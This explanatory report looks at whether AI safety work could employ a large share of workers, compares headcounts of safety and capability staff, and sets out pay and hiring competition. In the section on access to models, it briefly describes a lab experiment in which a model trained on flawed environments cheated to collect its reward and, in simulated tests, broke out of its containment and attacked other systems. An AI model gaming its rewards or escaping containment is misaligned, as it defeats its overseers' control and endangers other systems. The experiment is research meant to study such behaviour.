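# Can AI safety work employ a large share of the workforce? Labour supply in safety and capability research

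## What would it mean for AI safety to employ a large share of workers?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, because they fail, or because they pursue goals nobody intended. The work began at a handful of institutes and universities, and some companies and government bodies now have safety teams too. By one count, the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide in 2025. Many more people work on making AI more capable. Could safety work employ many more people, perhaps even a noticeable share of all workers, including those whose old jobs AI now does?

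The answer depends on what counts as safety work and on which share the questioner has in mind.

### Four kinds of work

Safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with what people intend, or to measure how dangerous they are. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out which of a trained model's internal computations produce which behaviour. Capability research, which includes engineering, is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to work faster or more cheaply. For example, an engineer might rewrite training software so that a model of the same quality takes half the computing time to train.

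Governance work covers policy, legal, standards and advocacy work on the risks of AI. For example, a lawyer in a regulator's office might draft rules on which accidents AI developers must report. Assurance work is applied, mostly non-research work that checks or protects AI systems in use, through auditing, testing, security, monitoring, compliance and human oversight. For example, a hospital that uses software to read X-rays needs a tester to check after every update that the software still finds the fractures it found before, even though her work produces no new scientific knowledge.

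Estimates of how many people could work in safety should treat research and assurance separately, because the need for each depends on different things. Every developer can use a published research result with little extra work, but a check covers only one system, in the version and setting tested. The need for assurance workers should therefore grow with the number of AI systems in use, while the need for researchers depends on how many problems remain unsolved and how well extra people can divide the work.

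Some jobs are hard to classify as either safety or capability work, such as training a model to follow instructions. In a common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to give the preferred sort of answer more often. This brings the model closer to doing what its user asks, which is alignment in the plain sense of the word. It also makes the model a far more useful product, which is the aim of capability research. Definitions based on the work's intended purpose can't settle how to classify it, because the employer intends both. Depending on the convention, an engineer who does this work all year counts as one safety worker, half of one, or none.

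Stephen McAleese had to make such distinctions for his count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). At AI companies, he included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and he acknowledged that many other employees may work on safety some of the time. He also classed several small firms that sell security for AI systems as technical safety, although much of their work would be assurance under this report's definition. His total therefore covers mostly research and governance, with a little assurance, and leaves out the auditors, security staff and compliance officers who deal with AI in ordinary businesses.

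### Full-time equivalents, supply and capacity

McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so five engineers who each give one day a week count as one FTE. Because many people work in the field part-time, the number of people can be much larger than the number of FTEs.

Labour supply is the number of people who offer to do a kind of work at a given rate of pay. How strongly that number responds to pay is the labour supply elasticity: the percentage by which it rises when pay rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a pay rise of 10 per cent brings forward roughly 20 per cent more people. If the elasticity stayed the same at every level of pay, the relation would be

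N = N₀ × (w / w₀)^ε

where N₀ is the number of people who offer themselves at today's pay w₀, N the number at the new pay w, and ε the elasticity. To multiply the supply by a thousand, an employer would then have to raise pay about 32-fold if ε is 2, and between five- and sixfold if ε is 4. These elasticities are invented for the example, and no real one would hold over so wide a range. Elasticity also depends on time. Few people can change occupation within a month, but over ten years students can choose different degrees.

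The number of people a field can employ depends on its absorptive capacity as well as on the supply of willing applicants. Absorptive capacity is the number of new people a field can put to useful work in a given time. Suppose a research group has five members experienced enough to supervise, and each can take on two newcomers a year. The group can absorb ten people a year if five hundred apply. If it doubles the pay and eight hundred apply, it can still absorb only ten, although they may be better. Higher pay raises supply at once, but it raises capacity only if it attracts or retains people who can supervise.

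### Three versions of the question

"Could AI safety employ a much larger share?" may refer to a share of AI researchers, of AI companies' staff, or of all workers. The answer can differ greatly depending on the group. For example, a hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. Management could move 450 researchers from capability to safety, or it could move nobody and hire 1,000 security, testing and compliance staff for its AI systems.

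| | Safety share of researchers | Safety share of all staff, assurance included |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5% | 1% |
| 450 researchers change sides | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 assurance staff join | 5% | 17.5% |

The transfer greatly changes the company's balance between safety and capability research but creates no jobs. The hiring plan creates a thousand jobs and gives safety a larger share of total staff than the transfer does, but it leaves the research balance unchanged. The first column of figures matters to someone who worries that capability research is outrunning safety research, while the hiring matters to someone looking for work for displaced employees.

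Safety's share can also rise without anyone taking up safety work. If the same company dismissed 500 of its capability researchers, its 50 safety researchers would go from 5 to 10 per cent of its research staff.

Neither plan would be visible in national employment figures, which is how the version about all workers differs from the other two. Half of a country's AI researchers could move to safety without noticeably changing its labour market. Conversely, a million new assurance workers in hospitals, banks and public agencies would be a large change in the labour market, but might not affect research staffing at AI companies. Evidence that safety teams at AI companies could double in size is therefore good news about research, but has almost no bearing on mass employment.

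### The scale of one per cent

Official statistics give the size of the last version, the labour force, which consists of people who have a job and people who are looking for one. Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* gives this definition for international figures, with the added condition that those looking are available to start. In *The Employment Situation*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the US civilian labour force at 170.7 million in October 2026, of whom 163.6 million had work and 7.1 million were unemployed. The Bureau's monthly figures since January 2025 lie between 169.1 and 171.5 million. The labour force fell by 178,000 in November, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026), which leaves about 170.5 million.

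The world total is less exact. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports a projection by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, that about 4.9 per cent of the labour force, or some 186 million people, will be unemployed this year. These figures imply a labour force of about 3.8 billion, with an uncertainty of some 40 million either way from the rounding of the rate alone. *The world labor force has grown by 37 million workers this year* (Gresser, 2023) cites an older figure from the same organisation of 3.6 billion for 2023, so the order of magnitude is reliable.

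| | Labour force | One per cent | As a multiple of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2026 | 170.7 million | 1.7 million | about 1,550 |
| World, 2026 | about 3.8 billion | about 38 million | about 34,500 |

One per cent of American workers is about 1,550 times the number of FTEs that McAleese found worldwide. Even if he missed half the field, the multiple would be near 800. The comparison is slightly uneven because he counted FTEs, while the labour force is a count of people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes anyone who did any paid work in the survey week as employed, and about 27.5 million Americans were working part time in October. Converting them to full-time equivalents would shrink the multiple somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion.

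The AI safety workforce is also small compared with ordinary monthly changes in employment. American health care added 42,000 jobs in October, about 38 times the world's AI safety workforce. The household survey behind the labour-force figures can't reliably detect a monthly change in employment smaller than about 650,000. If AI safety grew five-hundredfold in a month, and all the new workers were in the United States and previously had no job, the survey might not detect the change.

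So if safety were to employ a large share of workers, most of them would have to do something other than research as it exists today. The same point came up in the comments on McAleese's count. One reader compared his total with employment in climate change work to show how small the safety field is. Another liked the idea but objected to using the government's definition of "green jobs", because those are not research jobs. That objection is sound for research, but if assurance counts as safety work, the comparison with green jobs becomes fair, since most of the people doing assurance would not be researchers either.

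### Employing people and employing them usefully

Average weekly earnings in the American private sector were $1,307 in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, employing 1.7 million people would cost about $116 billion a year in wages, before payroll taxes, equipment or computing. A rich government could afford this, but the spending might not make AI any safer.

Here, a person counts as usefully employed if more work gets done with them than without them, after subtracting the work they keep others from doing. That loss can be large. A newcomer who takes a day a week of an experienced researcher's time has to produce enough to make up for what the researcher would have done in that day and to justify a salary that could have gone to a different hire or to computing power. A newcomer may fall short in the first year and make up for the loss several times over later.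 For large-scale employment to be useful, five things have to be true of the same person.

Workers have to be available to fill the jobs. In October, filling the 1.7 million jobs would have taken almost a quarter of all unemployed Americans, and other employers wanted them too. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person, though it also describes young Americans as almost locked out of the labour market. The United States had no large idle workforce in late 2026, so most recruits would have to leave other jobs, unless automation frees many more people than it has so far.

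Workers also have to be able to learn the work in a reasonable time, and the time needed differs greatly among the four kinds of work. Someone may learn to carry out a fixed test procedure in weeks. Learning to choose a research question that is both open and worth answering can take years of practice, and some capable people never get good at it. Unemployment figures are a rough indication that the people easiest to hire are not, on average, the people research groups look for. In October the rate was 2.6 per cent among American graduates aged 25 and over, against 4.1 per cent for the labour force as a whole.

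Supervision is absorptive capacity from the newcomer's point of view. Written procedures can replace some supervision in assurance work, but they mostly can't in research, because a supervisor's main contribution there is to tell promising results from mistaken ones.

Employing a large share of workers in AI safety would require continued funding. The benefits of safety research spread well beyond whoever pays for it, so a company has reason to fund less of it than society would want. Foundations and governments make up part of the difference. Assurance can be sold to businesses that need an audit because a law, an insurer or a buyer requires one. Without such a requirement, a business may decide not to get an audit.

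Lastly, the person has to add something that AI cannot supply more cheaply. This condition is harder to plan for than the others because the price of AI work keeps changing while people train. Someone starting a two-year course is preparing for the job as it will be in two years. The relevant price is that of equally good work, so an AI system that does a task badly does not yet remove the job, though one that does it slightly worse than a person for a hundredth of the cost may well do so. A person may also keep a job because a rule requires a human to sign for the result, but it is then unclear how much safety the signature adds.

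A useful worker must meet all five conditions, so the shares of people who meet each one multiply. If all 7.1 million unemployed Americans were available, and each of the other four conditions held for half of the people who met the one before, about 440,000 people would remain, roughly a quarter of the one-per-cent mark. The halves are made up, and in practice the conditions are related. People who learn fast need less supervision, and funders pay more readily for work that AI can't do. But a low share for any one condition limits the total, even if the other four shares are high. If only one person in a thousand could find a supervisor, the 7.1 million would yield at most 7,100 useful workers, however much money was available.

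## How many people work on AI safety, and how many on AI capabilities?

The figure of 1,100 full-time equivalents rests on one person's list of organisations, and nobody seems to have published a newer or more thorough count of the whole field. There is no such list for capability research. The available figures either include far more people than capability researchers, such as everyone an AI company employs, or count only indirect signs of the work, such as job advertisements and papers. Any ratio between the two groups therefore depends heavily on who gets counted.

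### How McAleese counted the safety field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese lists organisations that do technical safety research and, separately, those that do what he calls non-technical work, mainly policy research, governance, advocacy and forecasting. He estimated the number of FTEs at each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and what its people had published, and he describes each estimate as an intuitive guess. The technical list totals 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active in 2025, and the non-technical list totals about 500.

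He had made a similar estimate in 2022, which gives a first idea of growth.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The last column probably overstates the growth, because McAleese included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, and some of the additions already existed in 2022. He reports lower rates of 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs and about 30 per cent for non-technical ones, based on curves fitted to the 2025 lists alone. He also found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though some of them may have done the same work before they adopted the label.

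More than half of the active organisations on the list have five FTEs or fewer. The largest technical employer is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, with 31. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together account for 85 of the 604 technical FTEs, so if the list is right, about six in seven technical safety workers are employed elsewhere.

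The technical list includes some people who do field-building rather than research. It includes 20 FTEs at MATS, which runs a fellowship, and 18 at Constellation, which provides office space and programmes for researchers. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although the centre also studies the ethics and cultural history of AI, which have little to do with the risks that most of the other organisations on the list work on.

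The omissions are probably larger. A count of organisations misses people in ordinary computer science departments who do safety research without calling it that. These may include people who study how to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Coverage of China also looks thin, since the technical list has only one Chinese research group, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

### How large is the undercount?

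Several readers told McAleese that his numbers were too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while he had listed 30. Another was surprised at how few people he had listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A third reader tried to estimate the size of the error from McAleese's own revisions. McAleese counted fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016 in his 2022 estimate, but more than 100 for the same year in his 2025 estimate. If he notices researchers only some years after they start, the 2025 figure is also missing people who are already at work. Based on the size of past revisions, the reader suggested that McAleese was probably undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent. That would mean 900 to 1,200 FTEs in technical research instead of 600.

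McAleese thought this was a good observation, but his reply weakens the inference. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its current size since the year it was founded. This change raises every figure for the past, even if he had never missed anybody. Organisations founded by 2015 add up to 56 FTEs, but 30 of those are Google DeepMind's 2025 staff, counted as if they had been there since 2010. The total jumps to 108 in 2016 because five more organisations and research groups are added at their full 2025 size. Another reader recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high.

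So past revisions are weak evidence of how many people are missing now. The count is probably still too low, given the readers' corrections and the unaffiliated academics, but there is no firm basis for putting the undercount at 50 to 100 per cent.

Counts made in 2026 seem to cover only the frontier labs. If McAleese's growth rates held for another year, his lists would total roughly 1,400 FTEs in late 2026. Adding 50 to 100 per cent to the technical part would raise that total to about 1,750 to 2,100.

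### Counting safety staff inside the labs

The labs publish no figures on their safety staff. When they declined to give any to Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) compares that estimate with the money the companies spend on making their systems more powerful. According to the version of her column in Mint, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

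Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, including keeping AI systems secure and keeping them from driving users into psychosis, as well as aligning them with human values. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of these people aren't employees. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their job online.

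OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic gave the most specific reply, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not answer. The companies have an interest in a high number, and they could have settled the question by publishing their own figures. Their objection is still plausible, because a search of job titles misses safety work done by people in other teams.

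McAleese had earlier put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, a third of the Glass.ai figure. Some of the difference may be real growth, since the two counts were about half a year apart. Anthropic's total staff has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year since 2023, and at that rate a safety team of 40 would have grown to a little over 60 in six months. Differences in definition and method would have to account for the remaining 60 or so people.

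An engineer at Anthropic who maintains the filters that stop its models from helping with a chemical weapon could easily be missing from McAleese's count, which covered only full-time safety teams and estimated their size partly from published research. Glass.ai would include her if her profile mentioned the work. Anthropic would presumably include her too, along with a colleague who spends most of the week making the models follow instructions more faithfully and who might appear in neither outside count. All three figures would be defensible. If the company had 3,000 employees, to take an invented number, safety staff would make up 1.3 per cent on McAleese's count and 4 per cent on Glass.ai's. If Anthropic's own figure were 300, the share would be 10 per cent.

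McAleese's 40 is closer to a count of safety researchers, and the 119 appears to include a good deal of assurance work, such as security. The gap is wider for the other labs. Glass.ai found 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together, while McAleese listed 45 technical and 20 governance FTEs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had no entry for xAI.

These discrepancies affect the estimates for individual companies much more than the estimate for the whole field. Replacing all of McAleese's entries for the same labs with the Glass.ai total would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,370.

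Staff numbers also leave out computing power, which many experiments need. Olson writes in the column that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research, under a new "Superalignment" team, and that the team was gone within a year. A lab could give its safety researchers much more or much less computing power without changing how many it employs.

### The missing count of capability researchers

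The 11,000 employees in the Glass.ai comparison include salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and office managers, so safety's share falls whenever a lab hires more of them, even if its research staff stays the same. Calculating the ratio of safety to capability researchers requires a count of capability researchers, which nobody seems to have made.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has the best public figures on total staff at AI companies. Its database collects reported figures for full-time, permanent employees, mostly from company statements and the press, and rates each as "confident" or "likely". Epoch AI warns that the totals are not comparable between companies. The Google figure covers only Google DeepMind, so it omits many support staff who work elsewhere in Google but whose counterparts at OpenAI are counted. Companies also differ in how much they outsource.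 The database does not show how many employees do research.

Job advertisements are a closer guide because they specify the work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorised the positions that the leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work, which they call "go-to-market", was the largest category at both companies.

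| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

As Denain and Hutcheson point out, job advertisements show whom a company wants to add, and its existing staff may look quite different. We therefore can't conclude that 12 per cent of Anthropic's staff are researchers. A single listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires, one or none. A lab may also recruit researchers through personal contacts and advertise mainly for sales staff. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3 per cent of its listings, so it had about 700 openings in all and only about 50 in research. With so few research openings, one new team could shift the percentage noticeably.

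The research category is also a poor match for capability research. It can include safety researchers. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter whose author had an AI system sort the labs' vacancies, explicitly includes interpretability and alignment in its research category. The category can also omit people who work on capabilities. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds the simulated environments in which its models learn new skills, and OpenAI was hiring chip designers. Both groups help make AI more capable or cheaper, but some of their jobs would come under engineering or hardware.

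The mix of job openings also depends heavily on how a company is organised. In the newsletter's count, research makes up 36 per cent of openings at Google DeepMind and sales only 6 per cent, whereas sales makes up about 40 per cent at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind looks like the lab most devoted to research partly because the rest of Google sells what it makes. Denain and Hutcheson note that its job advertisements therefore reveal little about sales. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the newsletter's sales figures are about ten percentage points higher than theirs, possibly because of a different date or a different way of sorting the same jobs.

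This table shows how much this matters by keeping the number of safety staff at 373 and varying the assumption about everyone else. The shares are made up.

| Who does capability work at the four labs | Capability staff | Capability staff per safety worker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone not in safety | about 10,600 | 28 |
| Half of all staff | 5,500 | 15 |
| A fifth of all staff | 2,200 | 6 |

The ratio changes almost fivefold without any change in what the labs are doing. Even the last line doesn't compare only researchers, because the 373 include security staff and others who do no research. If only a third of them were researchers, its ratio would be about 18 to one.

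An estimate for the wider economy is much larger but has the same defect. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026, or 0.3 per cent of everyone employed. Experts at the center labelled about a thousand job advertisements by hand as AI development or not. The team used those labels and a set of rules to train a classifier, then ran it on 484.6 million American advertisements published since 2010. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that concerned AI development by the number of people employed. This method assumes that if half the advertisements for data scientists involve building AI, half the working data scientists build it. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge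 that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs.

The estimate is a clearly better measure of AI development than the centre's previous definition, which relied on occupation alone and would have counted nearly 28 million AI workers, some 54 times as many. But the 519,000 are a much broader group than capability researchers. The most common occupations among them are data scientist and data engineer, and many are vice-presidents of engineering or data managers. A data scientist who builds a model to predict which customers will cancel their insurance belongs in the total, though her work doesn't affect what the most advanced systems can do. The total probably also includes many safety researchers, since they train and adapt models too.

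McAleese's 604 technical FTEs equal about 0.12 per cent of this workforce, but the comparison means very little because his figure covers a narrow specialism worldwide, while the 519,000 covers a broad group of occupations in a single country. Far fewer than 519,000 people must do capability research at the frontier. The four labs had little more than 11,000 employees of all kinds in early 2026, so the number may be in the thousands or low tens of thousands, depending on how many other companies, universities and Chinese labs one includes.

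### What publications can show

Another approach is to count research papers instead of researchers. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He had a language model classify each item by title as safety, capabilities or something else, and fitted a curve to the safety share at each company over time. The share had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. That surprised him, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety work. The uncertainty ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

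Finke himself doubted that the measure was very relevant to what he wanted to know. It counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project with thirty authors. The three companies also differ in what they put on their websites, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work on a separate site that Finke had not searched, which might explain part of the decline.

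Secrecy is a more basic problem, and better data collection won't solve it. Another reader objected that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help improve their best models, while many are willing to publish safety research. Suppose a lab runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects. If it publishes 9 capability projects and 8 safety projects, safety makes up 47 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its projects. If it later publishes 24 capability projects because it has products to promote, the safety share of publications drops to 25 per cent, even though its researchers are doing the same work. Finke considered a similar explanation for Anthropic, that the people who work on capabilities and products may simply have become more vocal.

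The same reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models. This lowers the safety share of its papers but doesn't show that the company gives safety less attention when developing those models. Publication counts reflect what labs choose to publish, so they can't measure how much effort goes into safety or capabilities.

### Is safety research falling behind?

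Even without good headcounts, one could learn something from growth rates. A count that always misses half the field still gives the right rate of growth, as long as the missing half grows at the same pace as the rest. If safety staff grow at a yearly rate g and capability staff at a rate h, the ratio R between them after t years is

R(t) = R(0) × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t

If technical safety research grows by 21 per cent a year and capabilities research by 35 per cent, as McAleese estimates, the ratio of safety to capability researchers falls by about a tenth each year, to 58 per cent of its starting value after five years. For instance, a field that started with 600 safety researchers and 6,000 capability researchers would then have about 1,560 and 26,900. The number of safety researchers would have more than doubled, but there would be about 17 capability researchers for each of them, up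 from 10.

The 35 per cent figure is the midpoint of a range that one reader suggested in a comment on McAleese's post. The reader compared McAleese's growth curve with material from another source and said the capabilities field looked to be growing "more like 30-40% per year". The comment gives no headcount and doesn't define the field, so the figure is only a reasonable guess.

The 21 per cent is also questionable, because McAleese's curve counts each organisation at its 2025 size from the start. This leaves out growth within organisations, so the early totals look too large and the growth rate too low. If there were only 30 people in 2015, as one reader remembered, growth to 604 in 2025 would be 35 per cent a year, the same as the guess for capabilities. That reader may have had a narrower kind of research in mind, which would make this rate too high.

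| Technical safety growth | Capability growth | Ratio after five years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (fitted curve) | 30% | 70% |
| 21% (fitted curve) | 35% | 58% |
| 21% (fitted curve) | 40% | 48% |
| 26% (2022 and 2025 estimates) | 35% | 71% |
| 35% (from 30 people in 2015) | 35% | 100% |

Staff numbers at individual labs have risen much faster than 35 per cent a year. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently written in 2023, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February. Anthropic's later size can be roughly estimated from the filing for its stock-market listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last twelve months. Revenue over the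 full twelve months must have been higher than $33 billion, so by that measure the company had more than 5,000 employees, about 17 times the 2023 figure.

Nothing suggests that capability research as a whole has doubled each year. A researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic adds to Anthropic's staff but not to the world's supply of capability researchers, and a large part of the labs' recent hiring has been in sales. If the whole field had doubled each year while safety grew at 21 per cent, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would have fallen to 8 per cent of its starting value in five years.

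The number of capability staff at the leading labs has probably grown faster than the number of technical safety staff across the field. For this to be false, the labs would have had to put nearly all their new people into work other than capabilities. The size of the difference is unknown, and the 58 per cent figure comes from a calculation with one weak input and one guess. A better estimate may soon be possible. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page has a daily archive of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone could sort these by a fixed rule into safety, capability and other work, then track the shares each month. That would measure hiring intentions rather than staff, but with the same definitions throughout.

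The Glass.ai comparison is the least bad of the available ratios for estimating the balance within the labs, because both of its numbers cover the same companies at the same time.

| Ratio | Numerator | Denominator | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4%, safety share of lab staff, March 2026 | 373 safety staff at four labs | More than 11,000 employees | The denominator includes sales and support staff |
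| 0.12%, technical safety against AI development | 604 technical safety FTEs worldwide, 2025 | 519,000 AI development workers in the United States, 2026 | The two groups differ in place, date and breadth |
| 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, research share of vacancies | Open research roles, safety included | All open roles | Vacancies are not staff, and many capability engineers fall outside research |
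| Safety share of publications, falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI | Items with titles classed as safety | All items on the company's blog or index | Labs keep most of their frontier capability research secret |
| 58%, safety-to-capability ratio after five years compared with today | Technical safety staff growing 21% a year | Capability staff growing 35% a year | The capability rate is a reader's guess |

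## Do safety and capability employers compete for the same people?

Safety and capability employers compete for people who can train large models and run experiments on them, and capability employers can usually offer more. The overlap is large in technical research and much smaller elsewhere. For example, a lawyer who drafts reporting rules or a tester who checks hospital software has few skills that a team training a new model would pay for.

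### What the job advertisements ask for

Anthropic recruits for both kinds of research, so we can compare them within one company. It is seeking safety researchers for San Francisco (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*) and capability engineers for London (*Research Engineer, Pre-training*). Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents.

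| | Alignment research | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research | Strong software engineering; Python and a deep-learning framework; familiarity with large-scale machine learning |
| Helpful extras | Published papers, language models, reinforcement learning, Kubernetes | High-performance systems, language models, reinforcement learning, Kubernetes |
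| Typical project | Train a model to get round a safety technique and measure how often it succeeds | Compare how much computing different model designs need |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines. Someone with both skills and a record of careful experiments could apply for either a safety job or a capability job. In both, a typical project also involves changing something about a model, training it, and measuring what happened.

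The jobs differ mainly in their more specialised requirements. Pre-training engineers may have to keep a training run going across thousands of chips when some of them fail, which requires deeper knowledge of computer systems than most alignment projects do. Alignment researchers need to know which safety techniques exist and how they might break. An experienced engineer can probably pick up "some familiarity" with safety research faster than a safety researcher can learn to run a very large training job. But a list of qualifications is a poor measure of the ability to choose a good research question, which an engineer may lack.

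Formal credentials aren't the obstacle. Anthropic tells alignment applicants they need no certificates, and it lists a master's degree or doctorate only for the pre-training job. But a standard paragraph in both advertisements accepts a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

Some jobs combine safety and capability work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) describes post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, as improving the "capabilities, alignment, and safety" of its models. The company's pre-training advertisement includes a sample project on visualising a model's internals, which resembles interpretability work. Anthropic also looks for pre-training engineers who want to align models with human values, so it is recruiting for capabilities among people who might otherwise apply to safety teams. Other labs may stress safety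 less when recruiting for these roles.

### Pay, equity and access to models

Anthropic's advertisements also allow a fairly direct comparison of pay. Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) is a copy of an Anthropic advertisement from April, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer* is for a San Francisco team that scales up pre-training. In London, Anthropic offers the same pay for alignment research as for pre-training engineering.

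| Job at Anthropic | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Alignment research, San Francisco | $350,000–500,000 |
| Post-training, San Francisco, March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Pre-training, April 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Pre-training scaling, San Francisco | $350,000–850,000 |
| Alignment research, London | £250,000–270,000 |
| Pre-training, London | £250,000–270,000 |

The dollar ranges all start at the same figure, but the top of the pre-training range is 70 per cent higher. This would fit a company that pays newcomers alike but will pay much more for its most senior pre-training staff. However, the pre-training advertisement may just cover more levels of seniority, and an advertised range doesn't show what anyone earns. The scaling team expects people in the office five days a week, while alignment staff may need to be there only a quarter of the time.

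Staff also receive equity, a stake in the company that usually vests, or becomes theirs, only after a set period of work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher company valuation. Employees who stay can gain from one, including safety researchers whose findings might delay a release.

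The differences outside the labs are hard to put in dollars. Non-profits, universities and government institutes cannot offer a stake in a company whose value may multiply. Non-profit jobs often last only as long as the grants that fund them. Universities offer a few people permanent posts and many others fixed-term contracts. Government institutes generally have to fit salaries into public pay rules.

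They also can't offer the same access to models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed environments (simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards) that let it collect the reward by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of the system meant to contain it and attacked other systems, while several of the company's public models did nothing as severe.

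A university group could run a smaller version on a model with freely available weights, but it would need Anthropic's permission to use the company's own model and environments. Some outsiders do get access. The AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic plans to have METR review its recent incidents. But the company decides who gets access before a model's release and on what conditions, so a researcher who wants to study the newest models has a reason to join a lab even if the pay is the same.

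### Why revenue pulls people towards capabilities

An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run saves her employer money from the day the change goes live. Epoch AI describes revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic as remarkably high. Mint's report on Anthropic's stock-market filing put the figure there at about $6.6 million over the last twelve months, so even an $850,000 salary would equal only 13 per cent of that. Revenue that high gives the company plenty of room to outbid a charity, although the average doesn't show how much one more engineer would add.

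Commercial work also draws engineers away from research. Denain and Hutcheson found that jobs helping customers use AI grew within a year from 5 to 11 per cent of open roles at Anthropic, and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. Many of these are technical jobs for people who might otherwise have gone into safety or capability research.

The benefits of safety research are harder to turn into revenue than those of capability research. Many of the harms it could prevent would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may therefore lack sufficient reason to invest in preventing them. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, for example, the harm to her doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. A company that delays a release to run more tests may also lose customers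 to a less careful competitor.

Competitors can use published safety research too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such research must also be funded up front, and both features probably leave exploratory safety research in short supply. Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, something people can benefit from without paying and can use without leaving less for others. This is the usual argument for funding it with public grants. The same paper suggests that the law could require AI developers to insure themselves jointly, which would give their shared insurer a reason to fund research that reduces everyone's claims.

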